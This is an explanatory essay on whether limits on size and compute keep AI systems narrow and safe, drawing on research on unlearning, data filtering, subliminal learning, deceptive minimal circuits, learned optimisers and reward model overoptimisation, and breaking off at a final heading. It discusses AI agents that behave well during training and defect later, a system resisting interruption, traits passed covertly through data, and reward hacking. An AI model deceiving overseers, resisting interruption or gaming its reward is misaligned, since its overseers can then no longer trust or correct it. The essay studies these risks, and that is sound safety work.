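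Knowledge of the world still helps translation, as Drexler expected. On long Chinese and English texts that demand specialist knowledge, Hy-MT3 scored 88.93 and Qwen3.8-Max 92.30, both without thinking. Zheng's team suggests that larger models have more room to store facts. If so, a developer optimising for the best possible translation will want a broad model, but may prefer a narrower one if running costs also matter.

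The team tested only translation, so none of this shows what a specialised translator can do outside it, though one result is suggestive. The previous version sometimes continued or completed a text it was supposed to translate, as one would expect from a general language model, which learns by predicting how texts continue. The new version has mostly stopped doing this, which is the main reason the share of outputs with an instruction-following error fell from 16.5% to 9.8%. The training changed the model's behaviour but may not have removed its ability to continue a text.

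Hy-MT3 also seems to have a lot of spare capacity. Zheng and colleagues stored its parameters with about 2 bits each instead of 16, and no test score fell by more than 2.53 points. A model whose scores drop so little when its memory is cut by about seven-eighths was not under much pressure to save memory. In the formula for Drexler's argument, the weight λ on memory was close to zero, so nothing in the objective would have removed an unused ability.

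### One model for language and driving

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that answers questions about images and also moves a robot arm. The researchers took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. They represented each movement as a short string of numbers, which the model produced in the same way as words. The robot could then follow some instructions that never appeared in the robot recordings. For example, when asked to pick out an object that might serve as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock.

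Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) came closer still to Drexler's example in *EMMA*, a research project at the self-driving car company Waymo. They trained a model from Gemini, the general-purpose family that later produced one of the best translation systems at WMT, to drive from camera images. The model also receives an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, and it plans the car's path by writing out the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds.

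These experiments undermine a loose reading of Drexler's prediction, that translation and driving are so different that the same network would never do both. They do not refute the prediction itself, which was about an efficient translation system. Nobody who wanted only a translator would pay for a system like EMMA or RT-2. EMMA was expensive to run, could handle only a few images at a time and did not use the laser and radar sensors that Waymo's cars carry. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and could choose a movement only one to three times a second.

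Drexler's prediction is also easy to make true by definition. If a translation system can also plan a path, someone can always call it inefficient, since a leaner one must be possible. The prediction is informative about real systems only if developers have a strong reason to build the leaner one.

### What it costs to specialise

Drexler's 2019 report pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, some narrow and some broad, including services that develop new services. A common criticism is that he left out foundation models, which changed the cost of adding a service. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system for any single task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on one general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. In billions of dollars, the cost of covering n tasks is

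separate systems: 1,000n

one adapted model: 999 + n

For a single task, training a separate system and training a general model both cost $1 trillion. For two tasks, separate systems cost $2 trillion, while training the general model and adapting it costs $1.001 trillion. For a hundred tasks, the totals are $100 trillion and about $1.1 trillion. These amounts are invented, but whenever adapting a model is much cheaper than training one, starting with the general model is cheaper for anyone who expects to need a second task.

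The bill for training is only part of the cost, because someone also has to run the model every time it is used. Suppose a general model translates a page for 3 cents and a small specialist does it for 0.1 cents. If the specialist costs an extra $1 million to make, it pays for itself after

1,000,000 / 0.029 ≈ 34 million pages

A large translation service would soon reach that number, but a small business never would. The price differences at WMT in 2025 were even larger. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that translating the main test set cost $1.20 with a model of 8 billion parameters and $250.80 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best translator on the list and by far the most expensive.

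This partly supports Drexler's argument. Larger models cost more to run, so developers of heavily used services have good reason to make their models small. But they usually start with a general model and then adapt or shrink it, so the specialised model may retain abilities its task doesn't require, along with the general model's faults. If most specialised systems are built from a handful of foundation models, the same fault could appear in many of them.

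In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea in 2019 how strong and general language models could become, but he maintains that AI will still divide into specialised parts. He bases this on the computation needed for training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows with the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes about a hundred times as much computation. By this estimate, the computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each.

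The 100 smaller models would have 5 trillion parameters between them, ten times as many as the single large one. Drexler infers that together they could hold ten times as much information, but this is true only if they learn different things. Each would need to understand ordinary language and a lot of common knowledge to be useful in its speciality, so that material would be stored 100 times. Drexler also acknowledges that specialisation requires experts to choose the data and check the results, and that connecting many models adds overhead. He thinks AI assistance is rapidly reducing both burdens.

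In this newer picture, large models remain as coordinators, which interpret a request, divide up the work and pass it on to specialists, so generality becomes a speciality too. The essay's evidence that industry is already moving this way is rather thin, since it comes largely from one AI model's summary of another's research, which Drexler says he did not verify.

A long-standing objection to Drexler's approach is that it becomes harder to make sure a service is safe on its own as it grows more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general system. For example, a service that runs a company needs to understand markets, law and people, and a developer cannot leave out much of this without making it worse at the job. Defenders of Drexler reply that such a service could itself consist of smaller bounded ones. Both sides accept that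 the answer depends on how far difficult tasks can be divided up, which probably differs from one task to another.

Drexler points out that a coordinator model could direct enormous resources while having minimal abilities of its own. One that specialises in delegation might not know how to write malicious code but could still get it from another service. It would then be hard to infer what the whole system can do from the abilities of its separate parts. Limits on which services a coordinator may call would matter at least as much as limits on what it knows.

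### Trying to make a general model narrow

If specialists will mostly come from general models, Drexler's argument depends on whether further training removes the abilities a specialist does not need. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on examples of the task. Researchers found fairly early that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it.

Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small networks and artificial tasks, such as counting letters, so that they knew exactly which abilities each network had before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the networks often behaved as if they had lost an ability. But when the researchers examined the internals or removed a few components, they found that the ability was usually still there. Fine-tuning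 had added a thin layer of processing on top, which they call a wrapper. A few more training steps on a related task were enough to bring the ability back. The researchers found similar effects in language models that write simple children's stories.

We would expect this from the formula for Drexler's argument. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards good performance on the new task and does not penalise leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The training algorithm makes small adjustments from its starting point, and hiding an ability takes a smaller adjustment than removing it.

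Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning is training that aims to remove a specific ability or piece of knowledge. One of their experiments aimed to remove a model's Korean while keeping its English, and another aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Most unlearning methods rely on a guess about how a model without the unwanted ability would behave. Lee and colleagues didn't have to guess, because their models were small enough that they could train one without any Korean text. They then trained a second model, which had already learned Korean, to match the first model's outputs. The second model came to behave much as if it had never learned Korean either. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the second learned it far faster, so it had kept the Korean in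 some form despite being trained to match the first.

They next used distillation, training a new network with random starting parameters to reproduce the same outputs from the existing model. The new network learned the wanted behaviour, and this time fine-tuning could not quickly restore the unwanted ability. Both copies were trained on the same objective, so their different starting parameters determined whether the hidden ability survived.

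Retraining from random parameters takes a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried a compromise called UNDO. They take a model that has been through unlearning, partly overwrite a copy's parameters with random noise, and train the copy to match the original model's outputs. With more noise, the copy takes longer to repair and the unwanted ability is harder to restore. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

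This result is mixed for Drexler. Developers can remove an ability from a general model without understanding how the model works, but doing so takes almost as much compute as training a new one, so they lose much of the saving that made the general model attractive. The experiments also used fairly small models and abilities that are easy to separate. English and Korean have different scripts and vocabularies, whereas skill at finding faults in software overlaps heavily with skill at exploiting them.

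Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) examined that kind of overlap in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*. They first asked whether a developer can avoid the problem by training a narrow model from the beginning. In their artificial task, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must output whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of ones, without being given those positions. A guess that gets all but one of the positions right does no better than chance, so the network gets almost no signal that the guess is close.

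Suppose a task depends on three of 64 positions. There are 41,664 possible sets of three, and a network can learn the right one fairly quickly. If the task depends on twelve positions, there are more than three trillion possible sets, and training on that task alone may fail. But if the twelve positions are made up of four groups of three, and the training data include each group as a separate task, the network can learn the four easy tasks first and then combine them. Michaud and colleagues found this pattern in their networks, where some narrow skills were practical to learn only through training on a broader range of tasks.

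A developer who wants only the difficult skill therefore has to teach the easier ones along the way. The final objective doesn't specify them, but the system uses them to meet it. Drexler's argument is weakest in this case, because no leaner system does the task equally well without those easier skills.

The researchers then tried to extract particular skills from general networks by pruning, which means deleting components that the skill does not seem to need. They found that skills were often spread over many components and that the same components often served several skills, so deleting everything unrelated to one skill tended to damage it. It helped to train the network further with a penalty on every group of parameters still in use, which favours concentrating the wanted skill in a few groups and leaving the others unused. In several of their tests, pruning followed by some retraining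 worked better than distilling a small model from scratch.

That penalty essentially puts Drexler's proposal into practice. However, abilities that share components with the wanted skill can remain despite it, and a developer cannot tell from the objective alone which abilities these are.

### Keeping information out

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the unwanted material. Drexler's argument about missing information predicts that this should work better than any attempt to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filter looked for suspicious terms and passed doubtful documents to a classifier, which added less than 1% to the training computation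 in total.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given the best existing safeguards after training, whereas a few steps are often enough to undo ordinary unlearning.

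This is good evidence for Drexler's position on specialised facts. A model that has never read about a laboratory procedure has no stored copy of it to recall, or to recover with a small adjustment. The evidence is weaker for abilities that a model could work out from more general knowledge, because the researchers removed a fairly distinct body of text and their models were small by 2026 standards. A stronger model might reconstruct some of what the filter took out, as Drexler allowed when he said that inference can partly make up for missing information.

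Filtering was also limited because the models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. The same would happen if a model found the information with a search tool. This agrees with Drexler's claim, which covers information that enters a system during use as well as in training, but it means that filtering protects a model only if its later inputs are also controlled. *Orchestrating Intelligence* treats this as an advantage. Drexler suggests that developers could filter what a coordinating model learns and then give it selective access to outside sources, so that people can observe and restrict what it looks up.

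All of this assumes that a person or a program can recognise the unwanted information in the training data. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) show in *Subliminal Learning* that this assumption can fail. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers in the expected format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists.

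Although that training contained nothing about owls, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% before. Other animals and trees gave similar results, and so did teachers that produced computer code instead of numbers. Training on a teacher's output also passed on a harmful disposition. Putting the same lists into a prompt, without training, did not pass on the preference.

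An ability can also pass from teacher to student this way. In a simpler experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a small image network ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting parameters to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label in training, but it recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, where guessing would get about a tenth right.

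The explanation lies in the shared starting parameters. Suppose that learning something moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then changes by about g·Δ, where g records how strongly the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's new output, its parameters move by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

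η(g·Δ)g · Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, and it usually moves at least slightly closer. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers or an image of noise, because the step depends on how the parameters affect the output and not on what the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its g differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer applies.

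The experiments are consistent with this. Traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which according to the researchers had the same starting parameters. The proof covers only a single small step, and it does not establish which of the teacher's traits will pass to the student or how strongly. A favourite animal is also much simpler to transmit than, for example, a plan for making a toxin.

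Strictly speaking, subliminal learning does not contradict Drexler, because the information about owls did reach the student through tiny regularities in the numbers the teacher generated. But an inspector who read every list would find no mention of owls and might reasonably certify the data as harmless, so the subject matter of training data is not a reliable guide to what a model can learn from it.

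The result also helps to explain why distillation worked for Lee and colleagues. Their student began with random parameters, so it could learn the teacher's English without acquiring its hidden Korean. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher lacks this protection, as does a specialist fine-tuned on outputs from another version of its own base model. Starting from an existing model is usually much cheaper than starting afresh, so developers have a financial reason to choose the method that is more likely to carry over unwanted abilities.

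## Do limits on size and computing time keep out hidden goals?

An unused ability, such as the Korean that survived unlearning, does nothing until somebody prompts the system to use it. A hidden goal would be worse, because the system itself might determine when to act on it. It could behave well throughout training for the sake of some other aim, and stop once good behaviour no longer served that aim. Drexler's argument about resource use seems to apply here too. A hidden goal takes parameters to store and computation to act on, so penalising both favours a system that just does its task. The hope is that tight enough limits leave no spare capacity for a hidden goal.

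### Christiano's question

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned this hope into a mathematical question. A developer might search for a program that has predicted well in the past and rely on it for future predictions. That program might contain an agent with an unrelated aim, which predicts well only because it has worked out that developers discard bad predictors. Under other conditions, the agent might make false predictions that serve its aim. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain such an agent. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND and NOT, with no loops.

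He suspected that it could not. Such an agent must decide each time whether to predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. Replacing the gates that make this decision with a fixed "yes" leaves a smaller circuit that does the task equally well and can never choose to predict badly. If predicting takes 1,000,000 gates and deciding takes 50,000, the agent's circuit of 1,050,000 gates is not the smallest, because about 1,000,000 would be enough.

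This intuition is hard to turn into a proof. The deliberation may be so entangled with the predictions that nobody can tell which gates to remove, although the argument requires only that a smaller circuit exists, not that anyone can find it. Some tasks also require an agent. If a circuit must run any program it receives, and someone gives it a simulation of a scheming person, even the smallest circuit will compute the schemer's thoughts. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* therefore limits a similar conjecture to tasks that do not require deception.

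### Hubinger's answer

Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, given two assumptions. The first is that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with a good enough average score works by learning. Each time it runs, it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then follows it. One such task might be labelling a picture after seeing some labelled examples. The second is that for at least one task in the set, the policy the circuit finds is deceptive, which he uses broadly to mean that it fails harmfully on some input.

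He then merges the tasks into one. Each round of the merged task begins by picking one of the n original tasks at random, with equal probability, and continues under that task's rules. If a policy π scores V₁(π) on the first task, V₂(π) on the second and so on, its expected score on the merged task is

V*(π) = (V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / n

Because this is the same average as in the first assumption, a circuit reaches the required score on the merged task exactly when it reaches it on average across the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit is the same in both cases. That circuit is deceptive in some situation in one of the original tasks, and the same situation can occur in the merged task. The merged task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

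The proof is valid, but one commenter pointed out that nothing in it depends on what deception is. The same steps show that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misspells a word, so does the smallest circuit for some single task. The proof does not use the assumption about searching either. The converse is trivially true, because a single task is a set with one member. The result therefore shows that the open questions about sets of tasks and single tasks are equivalent, but it answers neither. Hubinger agreed that the proof generalises, but replied that the account of searching gives a reason to believe the assumptions hold for deception.

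The argument therefore depends on whether small circuits would learn as they run or use a table of stored answers. Hubinger argues that a table grows with the number of problems, whereas a learning procedure does not. If the table needs 1,000 gates per problem and the learning procedure needs 10 million in total, the table is larger once there are more than 10,000 problems.

Another commenter objected that people use machine learning to recognise images only because they cannot write a direct program for it. The smallest circuit need not be one that anyone could find, so the argument that it would not deliberate about deception should also imply that it would not run a search. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. If a circuit must handle enough of these functions, it is hard to see what could be smaller than a procedure that repeatedly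 steps downhill. That is plausible, but this procedure is very different from the kind of search that might produce a deceptive policy.

If the circuit does search, limiting its size may not make the policies it finds safe. The limit favours a small search procedure, which need not look for small policies. *training trace priors and speed priors* describes the same problem for penalties on computing time, since the fastest way to search may be to look for simple programs, and simple programs may be deceptive. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" from the circuit to the policies it finds.

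Christiano found the argument reasonably convincing but thought the danger might come from a different, unsafe search inside the circuit rather than from the search for small circuits itself. If so, developers could encourage the system to take the same precaution they took. Suppose a forecaster answers a question about the distant future by training a small model of its own and reporting the result. Its graders cannot check the forecast, but if they know that a penalty on computation makes a trained model more trustworthy, they will give higher grades when the forecaster has applied one. Christiano was unsure whether this would work but thought it plausible enough that developers should not give up on such penalties. The approach also requires the graders to know how the forecaster reached its answer, which is difficult when the forecaster is opaque.

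### Short programs and fast programs

A limit on size can favour very different systems depending on how size is measured. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes between how long a program's description is, how many steps it runs for, and how many gates an equivalent circuit needs. For example, a loop that repeats a million times may take one line of a program, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition.

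*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why a preference for short descriptions might produce a learned optimiser. To count as an optimiser, a system has to do the searching itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

Hubinger and his co-authors give the example of a long maze. Suppose the way out passes 10,000 junctions, each with two exits, so that storing the route takes 10,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might take only 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text, so a preference for short programs would favour it even if training included only this one maze. But that program may explore many dead ends, while the stored route needs only one look-up per junction, so a preference for speed would favour the stored route.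 They therefore expect penalties on description length to encourage learned optimisers and penalties on computing time to discourage them.

The variety of the task matters as well. In a toy model, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training can apply P bits of optimisation in total and that the system will face N situations, each requiring completely different behaviour. If the trained system does x bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs, and building that ability costs training f(x) bits, the total applied to each situation is

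(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes ten bits to build, so f(x) = 10x. With 5 situations, a system without search gets 200 bits for each, while one that puts everything into search gets 100. With 100 situations, the system without search gets 10 bits for each, and the one with search still gets 100. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that this model leaves out a lot, but the model supports Drexler's preference for bounded tasks. The paper suggests that building many narrow AI services might make learned optimisers less likely.

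A learned optimiser may not have the goal its developers intended. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors. The red-seeking agent will go to the chairs in a building with blue doors and red chairs, even though it is not hiding anything.

A deceptive agent also has to model the training process, behave well because of it, and recognise when it is over. In the 2019 post on circuits, Hubinger argues that a preference for simple programs may still lead to such agents, because many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple goals. Most of those goals are not what people want, and many of the optimisers would benefit from doing well in training. But checking whether training has ended takes time, so a penalty on computing time should make deceptive agents less likely. *Distillation of "How Likely Is Deceptive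 Alignment?"*, a summary of a later talk by Hubinger, accepts that deceptive models are slower but doubts that developers could penalise computation heavily enough without making their systems uncompetitive.

### Does training look for short programs?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that the case for learned optimisers relies too heavily on the idea that training looks for the shortest program. Gradient descent, the standard training method, instead adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and number of steps are fixed. A short program can also be too slow to use. One of the shortest sorting programs, for example, shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Similarly, a network with perhaps 50 steps in which to produce an answer has too few to generate and compare thousands of plans, and may do better with a large collection of rules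 of thumb.

The post makes an exception for tasks without exploitable regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where searching may require few resources compared with the alternatives. Its argument covers only systems that compare many candidates. A network that works more like a thermostat, continually reducing the gap between the current state and a desired one, could still pursue a goal. One commenter objected that efficient searches rarely compare many candidates, since people solve hard problems mostly by using analogies and breaking them into parts.

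The fixed number of steps has become a weaker limit too. Language models in thinking mode can read back their own reasoning, so they can take many more steps on a hard question. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that being able to store and recall intermediate results would favour learned optimisers, because it relaxes the limit on time.

A fixed limit also differs from the resource penalty in Drexler's argument. If a network runs all its layers for every input, leaving some of them idle doesn't reduce its computing time. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, which does discourage unused ones. If this penalty shrinks every parameter by one part in 10,000 at each training step, a parameter that never affects the output falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 100,000 steps. But a hidden goal could reuse parameters that the task keeps active. A language model needs some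 representation of lying to predict what liars write, so a hidden goal that involves lying may need only a small extra connection to use that representation.

The smallest possible circuit would have no room even for that connection, unless the task needed it, but real networks are rarely so close to the minimum. The translation model Hy-MT3 lost little performance under severe compression, so even a severely compressed network may have room for a small trigger. Distillation into a network with random starting parameters is more promising, since it did not pass on the hidden Korean. A hidden goal might disappear in the same way if it never affected the outputs used for distillation, but the new network could learn it from even subtle effects on those outputs.

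### Drives that training does not reward

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that developers should not expect hidden drives by default, whatever the system's size, because training, unlike evolution, does not select for survival. He compares AI systems with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often leaving them less able to survive in the wild.

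Drexler expects what he calls responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Even learning from experience need not produce a lasting self. When many copies of a system share updates based on what each encounters, the knowledge can persist even if no individual copy does. Training a system to win a game also does not train it to want to play often, or at all. Drexler adds that the usual argument that intelligent systems will seek resources and protect themselves applies only to systems that pursue final goals, not to those that can merely reason about them.

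This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems have animal drives. But an objective that ignores a drive for survival does not penalise it, and strong optimisation may favour such a drive if it helps with the task. For instance, a system working on a project for months might do better if it resisted interruption.

Evolution also shows that a system's goals can differ from what it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people rarely care about the frequency of their genes and sometimes choose not to have children. Nate Soares draws a similar lesson on the podcast Clearer Thinking, arguing that an AI that mostly does what people want in training might not do so at all if it became more capable.

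Drexler accepts that drives can arise in other ways. Language models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it. He also lists reinforcement learning, designs that maintain persistent goals, and economic pressure as sources. He considers these risks easier to address than built-in drives because they depend on particular choices in training and design. That may be true, but those choices are common. He worries more about systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement and values, which neither small size nor the absence of drives would prevent.

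### Imitation as a target

A developer could instead choose an objective that is safe even under extremely strong optimisation. Cohen and Hutter propose in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitating humans is such an objective. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. The better a system gets at imitation, the less likely it should be to do this.

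Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would still be dangerous. One is that a system must contain something that can plan in order to imitate people making plans, and that this planner might then plan to take control. They reply that a plan inside a computer does nothing by itself. If an imitator works out which emails someone would send to have a factory built, the factory won't be built unless something sends those emails. The need to imitate a planner does not explain why any part of the system would send them.

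Another argument is that an agent inside the imitator might cooperate during training so that it could pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would form the beliefs this would require. It arises only because it helps to predict human behaviour. Its actions during training affect nothing beyond the current computation, so it has no need to believe it is part of a machine on Earth that will still be running later.

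Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually degrade the agent. Another part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and the agent's only useful role during training is to approve that part's output, which they write "a rock could do". This resembles Christiano's idea of replacing the deliberation with a fixed "yes", but relies on gradual training instead of a search for the smallest circuit. If the agent and the imitating part share parameters, they expect training to favour imitation until the agent degrades. They compare this with a network that learns to recognise both pictures and musicians, then gradually gets worse at music when trained only on pictures. They do not claim that this settles the matter, because it depends on the design of future networks.

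Hubinger and colleagues had already given a reason for doubt. Predicting people may require something like human judgement, including motives, and a system that can reason about how people pursue goals may be able to use the same mechanisms to pursue goals itself. This makes it less certain that a system can imitate an agent without being one, though it does not show that the system would pursue goals.

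Even if perfect imitation is safe, some near-perfect imitators may not be. Suppose a system imitates people perfectly except on one input in a billion, where its error adds 20 to its loss. Its average loss rises by only 0.00000002, too little to measure, and the training data might not include any such input. Cohen and Hutter would reply, fairly, that someone still has to explain why the error would be a competent plan to seize control. But their case then depends on their account of what happens inside the network as well as on the safety of the target.

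The claim covers only extinction, and a faithful imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud. It also applies to fewer systems than it may seem to, because developers commonly train language models further by reinforcement learning after the models learn to predict human text. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and they want regulators to restrict them. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

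## What happens when strong optimisation meets a flaw in the objective?

Training a system to be competent requires a score for competence, and that score is usually a stand-in, or proxy, for what the developers want. A developer who wants helpful answers cannot write helpfulness as a formula, so she may train on people's ratings, or on a reward model's predictions of those ratings. A proxy can follow the real aim closely in ordinary cases and still contain errors. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what tends to happen when developers optimise for a proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

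### How selection finds the errors in a score

Suppose that every answer has a true quality X and that a grader gives it the score X + Z, where Z is the grader's error. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the grader overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The average quality of answers with score s is then

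s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer with a score of 4 has an average quality of 2. The score is misleading, but a higher score still means higher quality on average, so harder optimisation continues to help.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the grader scores quality exactly, except that one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates some answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

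| Answers generated | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

With 100,000 answers, the winner is almost always one of the ten or so that contain the trick, so the developer gets no better quality than they would from generating only ten. If the trick also lowered quality, as a confident falsehood might, the winner could easily be worse than an average answer.

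### Where the true score peaks

Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI wanted to measure this effect in language models, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked how the large one scored the results.

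They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model grades highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from their original distribution, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

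best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell that the true score is falling.

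One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a true score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, whose true score of 0.55 was slightly above the sponge's. The smooth curves show averages over many questions, and the true score on any single question can rise and fall unevenly as the number of answers grows.

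Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely did better than chance. Surprisingly, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The larger model did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner in this comparison of two sizes. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had roughly the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

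Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model might keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because in the bell-curve formula quality always rises with the measured score.

The experiment omits one source of error, which is that real raters may prefer answers that only appear to be good. It treated the large reward model's grades as the truth, so by definition they matched what people want.

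### What later work found

The pattern also appears in some newer methods that adjust a language model directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well too, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the objective for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

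Retraining the reward model on fresh data can postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining it at k points during optimisation should raise the final true score by βd ln k, as long as α and β stay the same. Because the gain is logarithmic, going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

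Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the data consist of M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible responses are relevant to any one prompt. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

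σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. About 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so no way of using the data can do much better than picking the best of those 2pM responses. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7. Allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise this limit and only gives the optimisation more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

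The limit rises slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested this using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, but ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Gains proportional to M or √M fitted the results far worse. Like Gao's team, they did not test real people's preferences.

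Sometimes the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained legal reasoning models with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers, and every one of those features changed in the intended direction. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

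### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

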